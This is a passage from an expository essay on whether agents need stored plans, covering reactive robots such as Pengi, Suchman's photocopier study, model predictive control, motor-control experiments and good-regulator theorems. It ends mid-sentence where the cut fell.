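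The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied in "Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?" (1991), granting that an agent can do a good deal without concepts or planning when its surroundings supply enough cues. But some tasks, such as taking precautions against a future danger or predicting what another agent will do, depend on things the agent cannot currently sense. Kirsh thought that other tasks, such as following a new recipe or taking advice, needed concepts because the agent must apply something general to a particular case. Herbert could respond to any can in front of it, but it could not anticipate that a party would leave too many cans to carry and bring a bag. A designer could add a reaction for parties, but then the designer would have done the anticipating, and a table of reactions to every such case would be enormous.

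Brooks's robots are good evidence that a machine without a plan can get around an ordinary office and even complete an errand with several stages. Shakey could not have operated in that office, but neither Allen nor Herbert could have accepted an instruction to fetch a particular box and block a particular door with it. The two approaches succeeded at different tasks, so the success of one does not show that the other was wrong for its own tasks.

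### Pengi and the ice cubes

Philip Agre and David Chapman, two students at MIT, used a video game called Pengo to test how much apparently planned behaviour a simple reactive machine could produce. According to Spector's *Situated Activity*, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it and try to kill it. Both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide, and a sliding block kills any bee it hits.

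*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that plays the video game Pengo without an explicit model of the world. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) explains the program further with an example in which no block is in line with the bee. If the penguin kicks one block to the right, though, a second block will stop it in line with the bee, and the penguin can then kick the first block again to kill the bee. A planner would plan to go to the left side of the first block, kick it, go to the top of it, and kick it again.

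Pengi may make the same four moves. Its visual system looks for particular arrangements on the screen, and a circuit connects each one to an action. If it finds a block that could be kicked against a second block and stop in line with a bee, the penguin goes to the first block. After the first kick, there is a block in line with a bee. Pengi is wired to recognise this arrangement too, and responds with the second kick. It makes this kick because the kick will probably kill the bee, whereas a program carrying out a plan would make it because it had reached step four. Pengi needs no record that the kick is part of a longer sequence.

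Pengi also represents things by their relation to itself. Shakey's model gave every box a permanent name, such as BOX2. Pengi registers "the bee I am chasing", which can be one bee now and another a moment later. Agre and Chapman call this deictic representation, from the linguistic term for words such as "here" and "you", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where. With this kind of representation, the same wiring works for every bee in the game.

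Agre and Chapman reported that Pengi played "a pretty decent game". It dropped what it was doing when something went wrong and took advantage of lucky chances, but it also did silly things in situations they had not yet wired it for. They denied that it acted without regard to the future, since the arrangements it looks for predict what will happen. It still does not plan as defined here, because it does not generate and compare several courses of action. Agre and Chapman had done part of that work themselves when they imagined typical situations in the game and designed the circuit to suit them. In this they resemble the toymaker who cut the cam, although Pengi, unlike the toy, adjusts to what the bees do.

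### Plans as programs and plans as advice

Agre and Chapman accept that people use plans, but they object to what they call the plan-as-program view, in which an intelligent planner writes the plan and a much simpler mechanism carries it out as a computer runs a program. They argue that the search for a plan becomes unmanageable as the descriptions of actions become more realistic, and that other agents change the world unpredictably. The simple mechanism also needs every detail spelled out in advance, and it has to know which object in front of it "BOX2" refers to, which can take a lot of knowledge when there are many similar boxes. Some planners make a new plan when the old one fails, but Agre and Chapman compare this to waiting for a car to hit something before changing direction.

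Their alternative is to treat a plan as communication, like advice from another person. Agre tested this in a small way with directions from his flat in Boston to the subway station, about three blocks away. He told people to turn left out of the door, go to the end of the street, cross Essex Street, go left up the hill and take the first right. Three people who did not know the area found the station without difficulty. On the way, they worked out several things the directions did not mention. Essex Street had no sign at that corner, a fence blocked the direct way to the hill, and a driveway and a parking lot came before the "first right".

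Agre and Chapman also filmed people playing arcade games together. When one player said "Turn left!", the other usually did not turn at once, because there was a wall on the left or a monster on the right. Neither player considered this disobedience. Agre and Chapman concluded that a plan is one resource among several for deciding what to do next, and that people use their own plans much as they use instructions from somebody else. Chapman (1990) later built a program called Sonja that could use a person's instructions while it played a game.

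Three walkers are a very small sample, and they followed someone else's directions, so they are only indirect evidence about plans that people make for themselves. Still, it seems that a plan leaving out so much can only work for an agent that already acts sensibly without it. Interpreting a plan takes intelligence, as making one does, so part of Ryle's worry about regress returns. Agre and Chapman can answer this if interpretation reduces to reactions like Pengi's, much as Fodor's instructions reduce to elementary operations.

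A walker who works out such a route from a map and remembers it still has a plan in the sense used here, no matter how much it leaves out.

### Suchman and the photocopier

Agre and Chapman owed much of this view to Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) reports her best-known study, of people using a Xerox photocopier with a computerised help system. Users told the system what kind of copies they wanted, and it chose a stored plan for that job. It then displayed the instructions one step at a time, moving on when its sensors detected the expected action. Suchman filmed first-time users, who worked in pairs and so talked about what they were doing.

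She transcribed the recordings in four columns. The first contained what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, and the second what it could detect, such as a pressed button or a closed cover. The third contained what the machine showed the users, and the fourth the designers' reasons for showing it. The first column was often full while the second was nearly empty. For example, the users might spend a minute discussing what "the document" meant without doing anything the machine could detect.

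Suchman found two kinds of trouble. In a "false alarm", users thought they had made a mistake when they had not. For example, someone copying a book had to repeat the same steps for each page. When an instruction appeared a second time, users could take it to mean that their first attempt had failed, because that is often what a person means by repeating an instruction. In a "garden path", users did make a mistake, but their actions still satisfied the sensors, so the machine displayed its next instruction and the users took this as a sign that all was well.

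Suchman concluded that plans are resources for action but do not determine its course in any strong sense. She gave the example of a canoeist above a stretch of rapids, who may plan to keep left, go between two rocks and then cut across to the right. Once in the water, the canoeist drops the plan and relies on skill in handling the canoe. The plan is still useful if it puts the canoeist in the best position to use that skill.

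The photocopier study supports this conclusion less directly than the canoe example does. The plan that failed was the designers' plan, stored in the machine. The recordings show that users' actions did not follow from it, but not what plans the users had. Users who say "now we need the other side" seem to have at least a partial plan, and the canoeist clearly has a plan. Suchman's conclusion is hard to reconcile with plans that are carried out exactly, but it fits quite well with Bratman's partial plans.

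### Do these systems use symbols?

Vera and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defended the older approach in *Situated Action* (1993). By then, some followers of Brooks and Suchman were claiming that planning and representation had little to do with everyday activity. Vera and Simon replied that the new systems were symbolic too. They defined a symbol as any pattern inside a system that stands for something and that the system uses to decide what to do. Pengi's "the bee I am chasing" meets this definition, because it stands for a bee and Pengi uses it to aim. Many of the signals that pass between the layers of Brooks's robots also meet it.

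If this is enough to make something a symbol, Vera and Simon are probably right that Pengi uses symbols. But the arms of Watt's governor would also be symbols on Bechtel's account, so finding symbols in Pengi is not evidence that it has a plan.

Defenders of planning had a better case against the critics' picture of a robot that follows its plan regardless of what happens. As early as 1972, PLANEX skipped steps that had become unnecessary and repeated ones that had failed.

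### Hybrid designs

From the late 1980s, many engineers combined stored procedures with reactive control. James Firby, at Yale, introduced "reactive action packages", or RAPs, in 1987. A package covers one task. It contains a test for success and several methods, with the circumstances each one suits.

Suppose a delivery robot has to load a crate onto a truck. One method, for light crates, is to pick up the crate and put it on the truck. The other, for heavy crates, starts with fetching a lifting device.

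1. The robot tests whether the crate is on the truck. It is not.
2. Its memory lists the crate as light, so it chooses the first method and puts the two steps on its list of things to do.
3. The robot tries to pick up the crate, but the arm cannot lift it. It records that the crate is heavy.
4. The robot returns to the loading package and repeats the test. The crate is still on the ground, so it chooses the method for heavy crates.
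5. When it has finished, it runs the test once more. If the crate has slid off, it starts again.

If a worker had loaded the crate before the robot arrived, the first test would have succeeded and the robot would have done nothing.

The robot does no planning, because a programmer wrote both methods beforehand and the robot never predicts or compares their outcomes. Yet after the second step it holds a list of coming actions, selected because of its goal and its information about the crate. That is arguably a plan, even though the robot did not compose it. Agre and Chapman thought "reactive planning", the phrase people used for such systems, was a contradiction in terms. In their view, most of these systems resembled the part of an older planner that carries out plans, supplied with a library of plans from outside. Firby did intend a separate planner to give his packages a rough outline of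 what to do.

Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky developed a similar design, the Procedural Reasoning System, at the institute that had built Shakey. They drew on ideas like Bratman's about committing to intentions. Agre describes both designs as attempts to combine two approaches that Miller, Galanter and Pribram had introduced. He contrasts them with Brooks's work and his own, which dropped plans altogether and treated order in behaviour as a product of the agent's continual interaction with its surroundings.

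A later design, *DiPRA* (2009), puts the planner and the reactive part in separate layers. It was tested on a simulated thief searching for treasure in a house with 19 rooms while avoiding guards. The upper layer chose goals and plans, and each plan activated a series of movement routines in the lower layer. Those routines worked out the details as they ran and could depart from the plan if the surroundings required it. In the simulation, the two-layer design did clearly better than control without the upper layer.

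Bryson, in *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, compared four traditions of design, including Brooks's and Georgeff and Lansky's, and found that they were moving towards the same three features: modules, a hierarchy for deciding which action comes next, and a separate process that monitors for dangers and opportunities. The monitoring process would let a dog on its way to its bowl stop for a dropped sandwich. Bryson takes this convergence as evidence that the features are useful, though she warns that a useless feature can also spread if it comes with useful ones. She uses "plan" to mean any established course for choosing actions, whether it comes from instinct, past experience or new reasoning. The convergence therefore suggests that robots with complicated tasks benefit from a stored order of actions, but they may not need to work out that order themselves.

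## Plans, policies and replanning in control theory

Shakey's programs stored a sequence of steps, while Pengi's wiring linked each situation to an action. Control theorists have worked out when this choice affects the result, and it makes no difference if nothing happens by chance. Suppose an agent follows a policy and always starts from the same state. That state determines its first action, which determines the next state, and so on. Anyone who knows the starting state can therefore list every action in advance, and a clockwork device that runs through the list will behave exactly as the agent would have.

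### When moves can fail

On the grid, suppose each move fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the agent where it was. The eight-move list (right, up, up, right, right, right, down, down) now reaches the goal only if every move works, which has a probability of

0.9<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.43

After one failed move, the remaining moves no longer lead to the goal. If the first "up" fails, the second takes the agent only to (2,2). The wall at (3,2) then blocks the next three moves, and the last two take the agent down to (2,4), three columns short of the goal.

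A policy that checks the agent's cell before each move will try a failed move again. It reaches the goal within ten moves if at most two of them fail. Adding the probabilities of no failures, one failure and two failures gives

0.9<sup>10</sup> + 10 × 0.9<sup>9</sup> × 0.1 + 45 × 0.9<sup>8</sup> × 0.1<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.35 + 0.39 + 0.19 = 0.93

Checking helps only if there is time to correct a mistake. With only eight moves available, the policy also succeeds with probability 0.43, but with nine the probability rises to 0.77.

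A fixed list can also make some use of the extra moves. Suppose the agent goes up three times, right five times and down twice, and stays where it is whenever it runs into the edge. One "up" and one "right" can fail without harm. If none fails, the spare moves push the agent against the edge. This list succeeds with probability 0.72 because the edge stops spare moves from carrying the agent too far, which is part of what checking does for the policy.

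The comparison is evidence against moving without checking whether the last move worked, but not against stored plans in general. An agent could keep the original list and go on to the next entry only after seeing that the last move had worked, much as PLANEX repeated failed steps for Shakey. This agent would also have a 0.93 probability of succeeding within ten moves. The policy does better only if a slip can take the agent somewhere unexpected. If a slip at (2,2) could push the agent sideways to (1,2), the list would have no entry for that cell, but a policy covering every open cell would.

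### Working back from the goal

Building such a policy requires finding a good action for every cell. Trying out routes is slow, since there are 4<sup>8</sup>, or 65,536, possible sequences of eight moves from the start alone. In the 1950s the American mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a faster method that begins at the goal and works backwards.

Let V(s) be the smallest number of moves from cell s to the goal, assuming for now that moves never fail. V is 0 at the goal, and for every other cell

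V(s) = 1 + the smallest V(s′) among the open cells s′ next to s

The open cells next to the goal, (5,2) and (5,4), each get a 1. Moving back along the top, (5,1) gets a 2, (4,1) a 3, (3,1) a 4 and (2,1) a 5. Two more cells touch (2,1), namely (1,1) and (2,2), and both get a 6. Below (2,2), the cell (2,3) gets a 7. The bottom of the pocket, (3,3), gets an 8, because its only open neighbour is (2,3). The full set of numbers is:

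```
6  5  4  3  2
7  6  #  #  1
8  7  8  #  0
7  6  #  #  1
6  5  4  3  2
```

From any cell, the agent should move to a neighbour with a lower number. It can store that move for each cell and then never has to consider a route, because the planning has already been done for all starting cells at once.

If moves can fail, V(s) becomes the average number of attempts needed. When s′ is the best neighbouring cell and each move fails with probability 0.1,

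V(s) = 1 + 0.9V(s′) + 0.1V(s)

The last term covers the case where the agent is still in s after its attempt. Solving the equation gives V(s) = V(s′) + 1.11, so every number on the grid rises by a ninth and the best moves stay the same.

The best moves can change if some parts of the grid are riskier than others. Suppose ice makes moves that start in the top row fail half the time. From (2,2), the top route has six moves but now takes an average of 10.2 attempts, while the bottom route has eight moves and takes an average of 8.9. The rule for (2,2) is therefore to go down.

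Engineers use the same method for continuous movements and call V the "cost-to-go". Suppose a motor has to swing a pendulum upright but is too weak to lift it there. If the motor always pushes upwards, the pendulum gets stuck where gravity balances the motor, much as the distance-reducing device gets stuck in the pocket. The pendulum has to swing the other way first to gain speed. A controller that reduces the cost-to-go will make it do this, because the cost-to-go measures the remaining effort and not just the remaining height.

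A table made this way works only for one goal and one arrangement of walls. If the goal moves to (1,5), someone has to calculate the numbers again. Tables also become impossibly large when the state has many parts. A machine described by ten quantities, each with 100 possible values, has 10<sup>20</sup> states.

### Planning again at every step

Model predictive control avoids the large table by planning only from the agent's current state. The controller measures that state and uses a model to find the best sequence of actions over a fixed number of future steps, called the horizon. It then carries out the first action, discards the rest and plans again from the new state.

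Take a trolley on a rail, x metres from its target. At each step a motor can move it by u metres, up to 1 metre in either direction. The controller looks two steps ahead and minimises

x(1)² + x(2)² + u(0)² + u(1)²

The first two terms penalise distance from the target, and the other two penalise effort. If the trolley starts at x = 1, the best sequence is −0.6 followed by −0.2. The controller makes the first move, which brings the trolley to 0.4, and discards the second. It then solves the problem again from 0.4 and finds a new sequence, −0.24 followed by −0.08. The second move changes from −0.2 to −0.24 because the new calculation covers one step further ahead, even though nothing unexpected has happened to the trolley.

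A horizon that is too short can leave the controller stuck. Suppose it starts at (3,3) on the grid and chooses the sequence of moves that ends nearest the goal, with distance measured in columns plus rows. With a horizon of three moves, it stays in the pocket, because every way out ends further from the goal. It needs a horizon of seven to find a sequence that ends closer, at (5,2). If it instead scores the end of each sequence with the numbers from dynamic programming, a horizon of one is enough. Planning in advance can therefore reduce how much an agent needs to plan while acting.

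The trolley's controller plans, but it does not keep a plan and act from it later, as the stored-plan model requires. It forms a sequence of actions from the target and the present state, carries out the first action, and discards the rest. Considering the second action still affects the first, since a controller that looked only one step ahead would have chosen −0.5 instead of −0.6. If the position sensor failed after the first move, the controller would have no second move ready, whereas one that had kept the sequence could still move by −0.2.

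Some real controllers are harder to classify because engineers often save computing time by starting each search from the previous solution, shifted by one step. For the trolley, which has a single best sequence, this affects only the speed of the calculation. At (2,3) on the grid, however, the top and bottom routes are equally good, so a search that starts from the last solution will probably find the same route again. The old sequence then influences later actions, as the stored plan does in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model.

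### The same controller without the planning

Solving an optimisation problem at every step can take too long for a fast machine or a cheap chip. In *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems*, Bemporad, Morari and colleagues (2002) showed how to do this work in advance. Their method applies to systems like the trolley, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, the quantity to be minimised is made up of squares, and there are limits on what the system can do. It divides the possible states into regions and gives a simple formula for the action in each one.

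For the trolley, the formulas come from working backwards, as on the grid. Once the trolley has reached x(1), the best second move covers half the remaining distance, and the cost of that last step is x(1)²/2. The best first move therefore minimises

u(0)² + 1.5 × (x + u(0))²

which gives u(0) = −0.6x. More than 1.67 metres from the target, this formula would call for a move of over 1 metre, so the motor moves the full metre it is capable of. The whole controller fits in a small table:

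| Trolley's position x | Move u |
|---|---|
| below −1.67 | 1 |
| −1.67 to 1.67 | −0.6x |
| above 1.67 | −1 |

At x = 1 the table gives −0.6, the same move that the planning controller found by comparing sequences. The table and the planning controller also agree at every other position. Bemporad and Heemels describe this equivalence as a general result for model predictive control of such systems. Engineers call the version that uses a table "explicit model predictive control".

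The tables can be larger than this. In a common test problem, the controller can only speed up or slow down a moving object, within limits on its speed and acceleration. With a horizon of 20 steps, the exact solution has 205 regions. The number of regions typically grows exponentially with the number of limits, so explicit control is most practical for machines with one or two controls and no more than about ten state variables.

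Two trolleys could therefore move identically while only one of their controllers plans as it acts. The other finds the right region of its table and multiplies two numbers. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that an agent must plan while acting to produce behaviour that looks planned. It does not show that planning is unnecessary, because Bemporad and colleagues' algorithm has to compare possible futures before the trolley moves. The planning controller is also easier to adapt when conditions change. If a worn motor can move the trolley only half a metre per step, an engineer can give the planning controller the new limit, but has to recalculate the other controller's table.

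### Does the brain store a path for the hand?

When someone reaches for a cup, their hand could take countless paths. According to the desired-trajectory account, the brain first chooses one path and a speed for each part of it. This trajectory is a stored plan, which a simpler system then makes the arm follow, using feedback to correct any departure from it.

The account became popular partly because people's reaches look so regular. The hand usually travels in a nearly straight line, and its speed rises and falls smoothly. In 1985 Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan showed that one could predict this pattern by assuming that the movement is as smooth as possible, in the sense that it minimises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. For a reach of length D that lasts for time T, their model puts the hand at

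x(t) = D(10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵), where τ = t/T

After a quarter of the time the hand has covered only about a tenth of the distance, and after half the time it is halfway there.

Emilio Bizzi and colleagues had found more direct evidence in 1984, in monkeys that could neither feel nor see the arm they were moving. As a monkey began to point at a target, a motor pushed its forearm all the way there. When the motor let go, the arm moved back towards its starting point before returning to the target. It seemed to be following a position that advanced gradually, as it would if the brain had stored a trajectory.

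Michael Jordan, who had earlier designed the network with "plan units", and Emanuel Todorov proposed an alternative in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002). They suggested that the brain uses a rule that turns its latest estimate of the body's state into muscle commands. The rule is the best one for the task, given that muscles are noisy and sensation arrives late. It contains no desired path, and the regular paths we see are what it usually produces.

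Such a rule corrects an error only if the error matters for the task. Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, define a deviation as redundant if it leaves the cost-to-go unchanged. On the grid, an agent pushed from (2,2) to (1,1) is still six moves from the goal. It should carry on from there, whereas an agent that tracks a stored path would waste two moves going back to (2,2).

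In the body, unnecessary corrections take effort and can make the result less accurate, because stronger muscle commands are noisier. Suppose a person has to keep the midpoint between their hands at zero, and one hand is 3 centimetres to the right of zero and the other is 1 centimetre to the left. The best correction moves each hand 1 centimetre to the left. If the brain had stored a target position of zero for each hand, it would move the first hand 3 centimetres to the left and the second 1 centimetre to the right. If the typical error in each movement is a tenth of its length, the midpoint will typically be off by about 0.07 centimetres after the best correction and 0.16 centimetres after the other.

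In Todorov and Jordan's simulations of a similar task, two points started 20 centimetres apart and had to stop at the same place, which could be anywhere. They always stopped close together, but the place varied considerably from trial to trial. Todorov and Jordan also prove that making a controller minimise other costs, such as distance from a desired trajectory, generally makes it worse at the original task. The proof assumes that the controller is the best possible for its costs. A brain that cannot find the best control rule might still do well with a stored trajectory, which is easier to compute.

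### Experiments that separate the accounts

Todorov and Jordan tested their theory by asking people to move a hand through a series of targets. The hand's path varied less at the targets than between them, as the theory predicts. They then added more targets along each person's average path. If people were already tracking a stored trajectory, the extra targets should have made little difference, but the variation became more even along the path.

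In 2007 Jörn Diedrichsen had people reach with both hands to move either two cursors, one with each hand, or a single cursor placed midway between the hands. When a force pushed one hand off course, only that hand corrected the error in the two-cursor task, but both hands did in the one-cursor task. The hands made similar movements in the two tasks, so a stored trajectory for each hand does not easily explain why the corrections differed.

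Joseph Nashed, Frédéric Crevecoeur and Stephen Scott obtained a similar result with one hand in 2012. People reached for either a small dot or a wide bar, and on some trials a sudden load pushed the arm sideways. When reaching for the dot, they returned to it after the push, but when reaching for the bar, they headed for a different part of it. The difference appeared in their muscle activity within about 70 milliseconds of the push. I think these two experiments are the strongest evidence against a fixed trajectory for ordinary reaches, because the average movements were alike and only the goals differed.

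Stiffness could also explain the behaviour of Bizzi's monkeys. Muscles on both sides of a joint can tighten in advance to steady the arm, and a stiff arm resists a push in any direction, even towards the target. Tyler Cluff and Stephen Scott found in 2015 that people's arms moved back towards their original path after a push only when movement time was strictly limited. People also returned to a path when the task was to stay within it. This suggests that the brain can track a trajectory but does so mainly when the task requires it.

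The best evidence for stored trajectories comes from tasks in which the path matters. In 2016 Aaron Wong, Jeff Goldsmith and John Krakauer found that people took longer to start a reach that had to curve around obstacles. The extra delay did not depend on how sharply the path curved, and it was absent for ordinary point-to-point reaches. When a movement needs a particular shape, people therefore seem to prepare that shape before they start. This also fits the curved paths that Jax and Rosenbaum's participants carried over from one trial to the next.

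Michael Mistry and colleagues found in 2013 that people may prefer a straight path even when it takes more effort. A robot arm pushed the hand off course and then back towards the target, so yielding to it took the least effort. But with practice, people moved back towards their usual straight path. Optimal feedback control can account for this by adding a penalty for leaving that path, but the theory then includes something close to a desired trajectory.

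An agent might also switch between methods. Lago (2026), in *Mechanistic Foundations of Goal-Directed Control*, simulated a two-joint arm with a learned "gate" that chose between reacting to the present situation and acting on a predicted sequence about ten steps long. The gate came to favour prediction when the target was far away and large errors were acceptable, and reaction when the target was close and the movement had to be precise. It learned this pattern only when it could use prediction errors from enough recent steps. With four steps or fewer it favoured neither method, while with 32 the pattern was clear. The simulation shows that one system can learn to use both methods, but it is not direct evidence that people do.

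Even the experiments with dots and bars do not show that people reach without planning. In 1993 Bruce Hoff and Michael Arbib turned the smoothest-path model into a form of model predictive control. At each moment, their model computes a new smooth path from the hand's current position to the target and uses only the first part of it. If the target moves, the next path ends at the target's new position. A brain that worked this way would plan throughout the reach without keeping any trajectory for long.

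## Whether successful control requires a model of the world

Planning needs a world model because it involves predicting the results of possible actions. A proof that every successful agent must have a world model would therefore support the case for plans, by showing that such agents have the information planning uses. It would not prove that they plan, since a person can own a map and never work out a route. There are several such theorems, but their definitions of a model differ, as does the degree of success they assume.

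### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, wanted to show that model-making is compulsory rather than optional. If they were right, an engineer could start by building a model without worrying that some other approach would be better, and brain scientists would know that the brain must model its surroundings. They were mainly interested in regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance. A cow's skin senses cold air, for example, so its body can produce more heat before its blood cools. They considered feedback from the error inferior, because the blood has to cool before the correction begins.

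Their setting has three parts: the state of the system (s), the regulator's action (r), and an outcome (z) that s and r determine together. They measure success by the entropy of the outcome, which reflects how widely it varies. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and the best regulator makes it as small as possible.

Suppose a room loses 0, 1 or 2 degrees in an hour, depending on the weather, and the regulator can add any whole number of degrees. The outcome is the change in temperature, z = r − s, where r is the number of degrees added and s is the number lost. If the regulator adds exactly what the room loses, z is always 0, so the outcome's entropy is zero.

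The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that in some state the best regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two actions have different outcomes.
2. Taking one of them a little more often and the other a little less often can make the probabilities of those two outcomes more unequal, which lowers the entropy. For instance, two outcomes with probabilities of 0.5 each have an entropy of 1 bit, but with 0.6 and 0.4 it falls to 0.97.
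3. The regulator was therefore not the best. So in any given state, all the actions that the best regulator takes must have the same outcome.
4. One can then keep one of those actions for each state and drop the rest without changing the outcomes. This leaves a rule, r = h(s), that gives one action for each state.

Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a rule a model of the system because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping". They acknowledge that some of the best regulators are not models even in this sense, and describe these as unnecessarily complex. For example, a regulator that chooses at random between two identical heaters in the room regulates perfectly, but its actions do not depend on the state alone. The theorem covers only the simplest of the best regulators, although the paper's title refers to every good one.

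A bigger problem is that h is just a deterministic policy. As Richens and colleagues point out, it could give the same action in every state. If the walls are so thick that the weather has no effect on the room, a heater that is always off keeps the temperature constant. Its rule assigns "off" to every kind of weather, so by this definition the heater is a model of the weather. Low entropy does not guarantee a good outcome either. A regulator that always adds 5 degrees more than the room loses has an entropy of zero, but it would soon make the room unbearably hot.

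According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Conant and Ashby's original paper has more than 1,700 citations, and people still debate whether it shows what its title claims. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to outcomes that depend partly on chance, but this does not make h, the mapping from the system's states to the regulator's, any more like a world model.

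johnswentworth (2023), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, tries to make up for what is missing. He notes that a regulator of Conant and Ashby's kind need not reconstruct the system's variables internally, and argues that an information bottleneck can force it to. Suppose an agent studies a map of the grid but has to give the map back before it learns which cell it must reach. If it is to do well whatever the goal turns out to be, its memory has to preserve every difference between possible maps that would matter for some goal. An agent that learned the goal first could work out a route, remember that and forget the walls. So it is uncertainty about future goals that makes a model necessary here, and an agent with one known goal could store a plan instead.

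### The internal model principle

The control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a more exact result in 1976. Their internal model principle applies under these assumptions:

- The system is linear, does not change over time and has a finite number of state variables.
- The disturbance and the target follow a known type of rule. For example, they may stay constant, rise steadily or oscillate at a fixed rate.
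- The controller must keep the whole arrangement stable and bring the error all the way to zero.
- It must still do so if the system's properties turn out to be slightly different from what the designer expected.

Francis and Wonham showed that a linear controller that keeps a variable on target despite disturbances, even when the system's parameters change slightly, must use feedback from that variable and contain a copy of the rule by which the disturbance and the target change.

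The heater with a stored number z is a simple example. The disturbance is the heat loss d, which stays constant and so follows the rule d(t+1) = d(t). When the error is zero, z follows the same rule, z(t+1) = z(t), so it can keep matching the loss.

On a cooling evening the loss might instead rise by 0.05 degrees at every step. The stored number grows by a tenth of the error at each step, so it can keep up only if the error stays at 0.5, and the room remains half a degree too cold. The heater can correct this if it has a second stored number, w, for the rate at which the loss is rising:

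z(t+1) = z(t) + w(t) + 0.1 × e(t)

w(t+1) = w(t) + 0.01 × e(t)

The error now falls to zero as w settles at 0.05. To cancel a loss that rises and falls once a day, the heater would need stored quantities that also oscillate daily.

The principle does not apply to the first heater, which had no stored number, because it settles at 18 degrees instead of 20. It also does not apply if an engineer adds 1 degree of background heat at every step. That heater reaches 20 degrees when the loss is 1, but it settles at 19 if someone opens a window and the loss rises to 1.5.

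The internal model principle proves that some successful controllers must contain a model, but that model describes how the disturbance changes, not the effects of the controller's own actions. Nobody could use z to work out how warm the room would be after an hour at full power, so z is not the kind of world model that planning requires. A controller can therefore satisfy the principle without being able to compare possible futures.

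### Beliefs that an observer can ascribe

Both theorems leave out many cases, including robots and simulated creatures that do their tasks without an obvious internal model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that covers these too, by changing what it means to have a model.

Virgo and colleagues treat the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. At each step the agent's internal state determines its action. The environment changes in response and sends back a sensor reading, which changes the agent's state. An observer picks a "good set", the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a "regulating set", a group of combinations that is forward-closed, meaning that the two machines never leave it once they are in it.

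One example is a thermostat with two internal states, on and off. The room warms by 1 degree per step when the thermostat is on and cools by 1 degree per step when it is off. After each change, a sensor reads "cold" if the temperature is below 20 and "warm" otherwise. A cold reading switches the thermostat on and a warm reading switches it off. The good set is every combination of thermostat state and room temperature in which the temperature is from 18 to 21.

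If the thermostat is on at 19 degrees, the room warms to 20 and the thermostat switches off. The room then cools to 19 and the thermostat switches on again. The combinations (on, 19) and (off, 20) form a regulating set.

The observer can now ascribe beliefs to the thermostat. In each internal state, it "believes" that the temperature is one of those the regulating set pairs with that state. So it "believes" that the temperature is 19 degrees when it is on and 20 when it is off. These beliefs change as they should. Someone who knew that the room was at 19 degrees with the heating on, and then got a warm reading, would conclude that the room was now at 20, which is the belief the observer ascribes to the thermostat after it switches off.

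A larger regulating set gives the same thermostat different beliefs:

| Regulating set | Belief when on | Belief when off |
|---|---|---|
| Two combinations | 19 | 20 |
| Largest possible, six combinations | 18, 19 or 20 | 19, 20 or 21 |

The beliefs in the lower row are also consistent, because Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget some of what it could have worked out. The beliefs in each row follow from the observer's choice of regulating set, so neither row shows what the thermostat really believes.

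Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, updating them consistently, and acting so that, according to those beliefs, it will continue to succeed. Conversely, any agent that can be interpreted this way is a good regulator. The theorem assumes that time passes in steps and that nothing happens by chance, but it assumes nothing about how the agent is built.

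The ascribed model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this example and conclude that it makes little sense to take the doorstop's model seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects, and whose ascribed beliefs would change a great deal with the evidence. Most agents fall between the two.

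Their result explains how a machine without an obvious model can be a good regulator, but for the same reason it offers little support for the view that control requires stored plans. To work out which beliefs to attribute to a thermostat, the observer has to know how the room responds to heating. That knowledge is in the observer's description of the environment, while the thermostat needs only its two states and a switch. If even a doorstop has a model in this sense, having one is not evidence of planning.

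### Getting a model out of an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming a much more capable agent, one that does well at a large range of goals it is given, some with many stages. They prove that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out how its environment behaves. The resulting model, unlike Conant and Ashby's h, is a world model of the kind that planning requires.

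The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and rules that do not change over time. The agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. Two numbers describe how capable the agent is. The failure rate, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. The goal depth, n, is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence for which that guarantee holds.

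The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and see which it goes for. Take the icy top row of the grid again, where a move to the right from (2,1) reaches (3,1) with probability P = 0.5. An investigator who does not know P asks the agent to achieve either of these goals:

- Begin with a move to the right. Then try the icy move 25 times and succeed **at most** k times.
- Begin with a move to the left. Then try the icy move 25 times and succeed **more than** k times.

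The opening move only shows which goal the agent has chosen. There is no time limit, so the agent can always return to (2,1) for its next attempt. Each attempt counts as two subgoals, one for making the move and one for the result, and the opening move adds another, so the goal depth is 51. The agent's chances depend on k:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes |
|---|---|---|
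| 10 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 11 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 13 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 14 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

With a failure rate of 0.1, the agent has to begin to the left when k is 11, because it is much less likely to achieve the other goal. When k is 13 it has to begin to the right, and at 12 it may do either. The investigator raises k one step at a time and finds that the agent switches at 12 or 13. Dividing that number by 25 gives an estimate for P of 0.48 or 0.52. The investigator can repeat this for every state, action and outcome to get all the transition probabilities without looking inside the agent.

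Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate P̂ is never larger than

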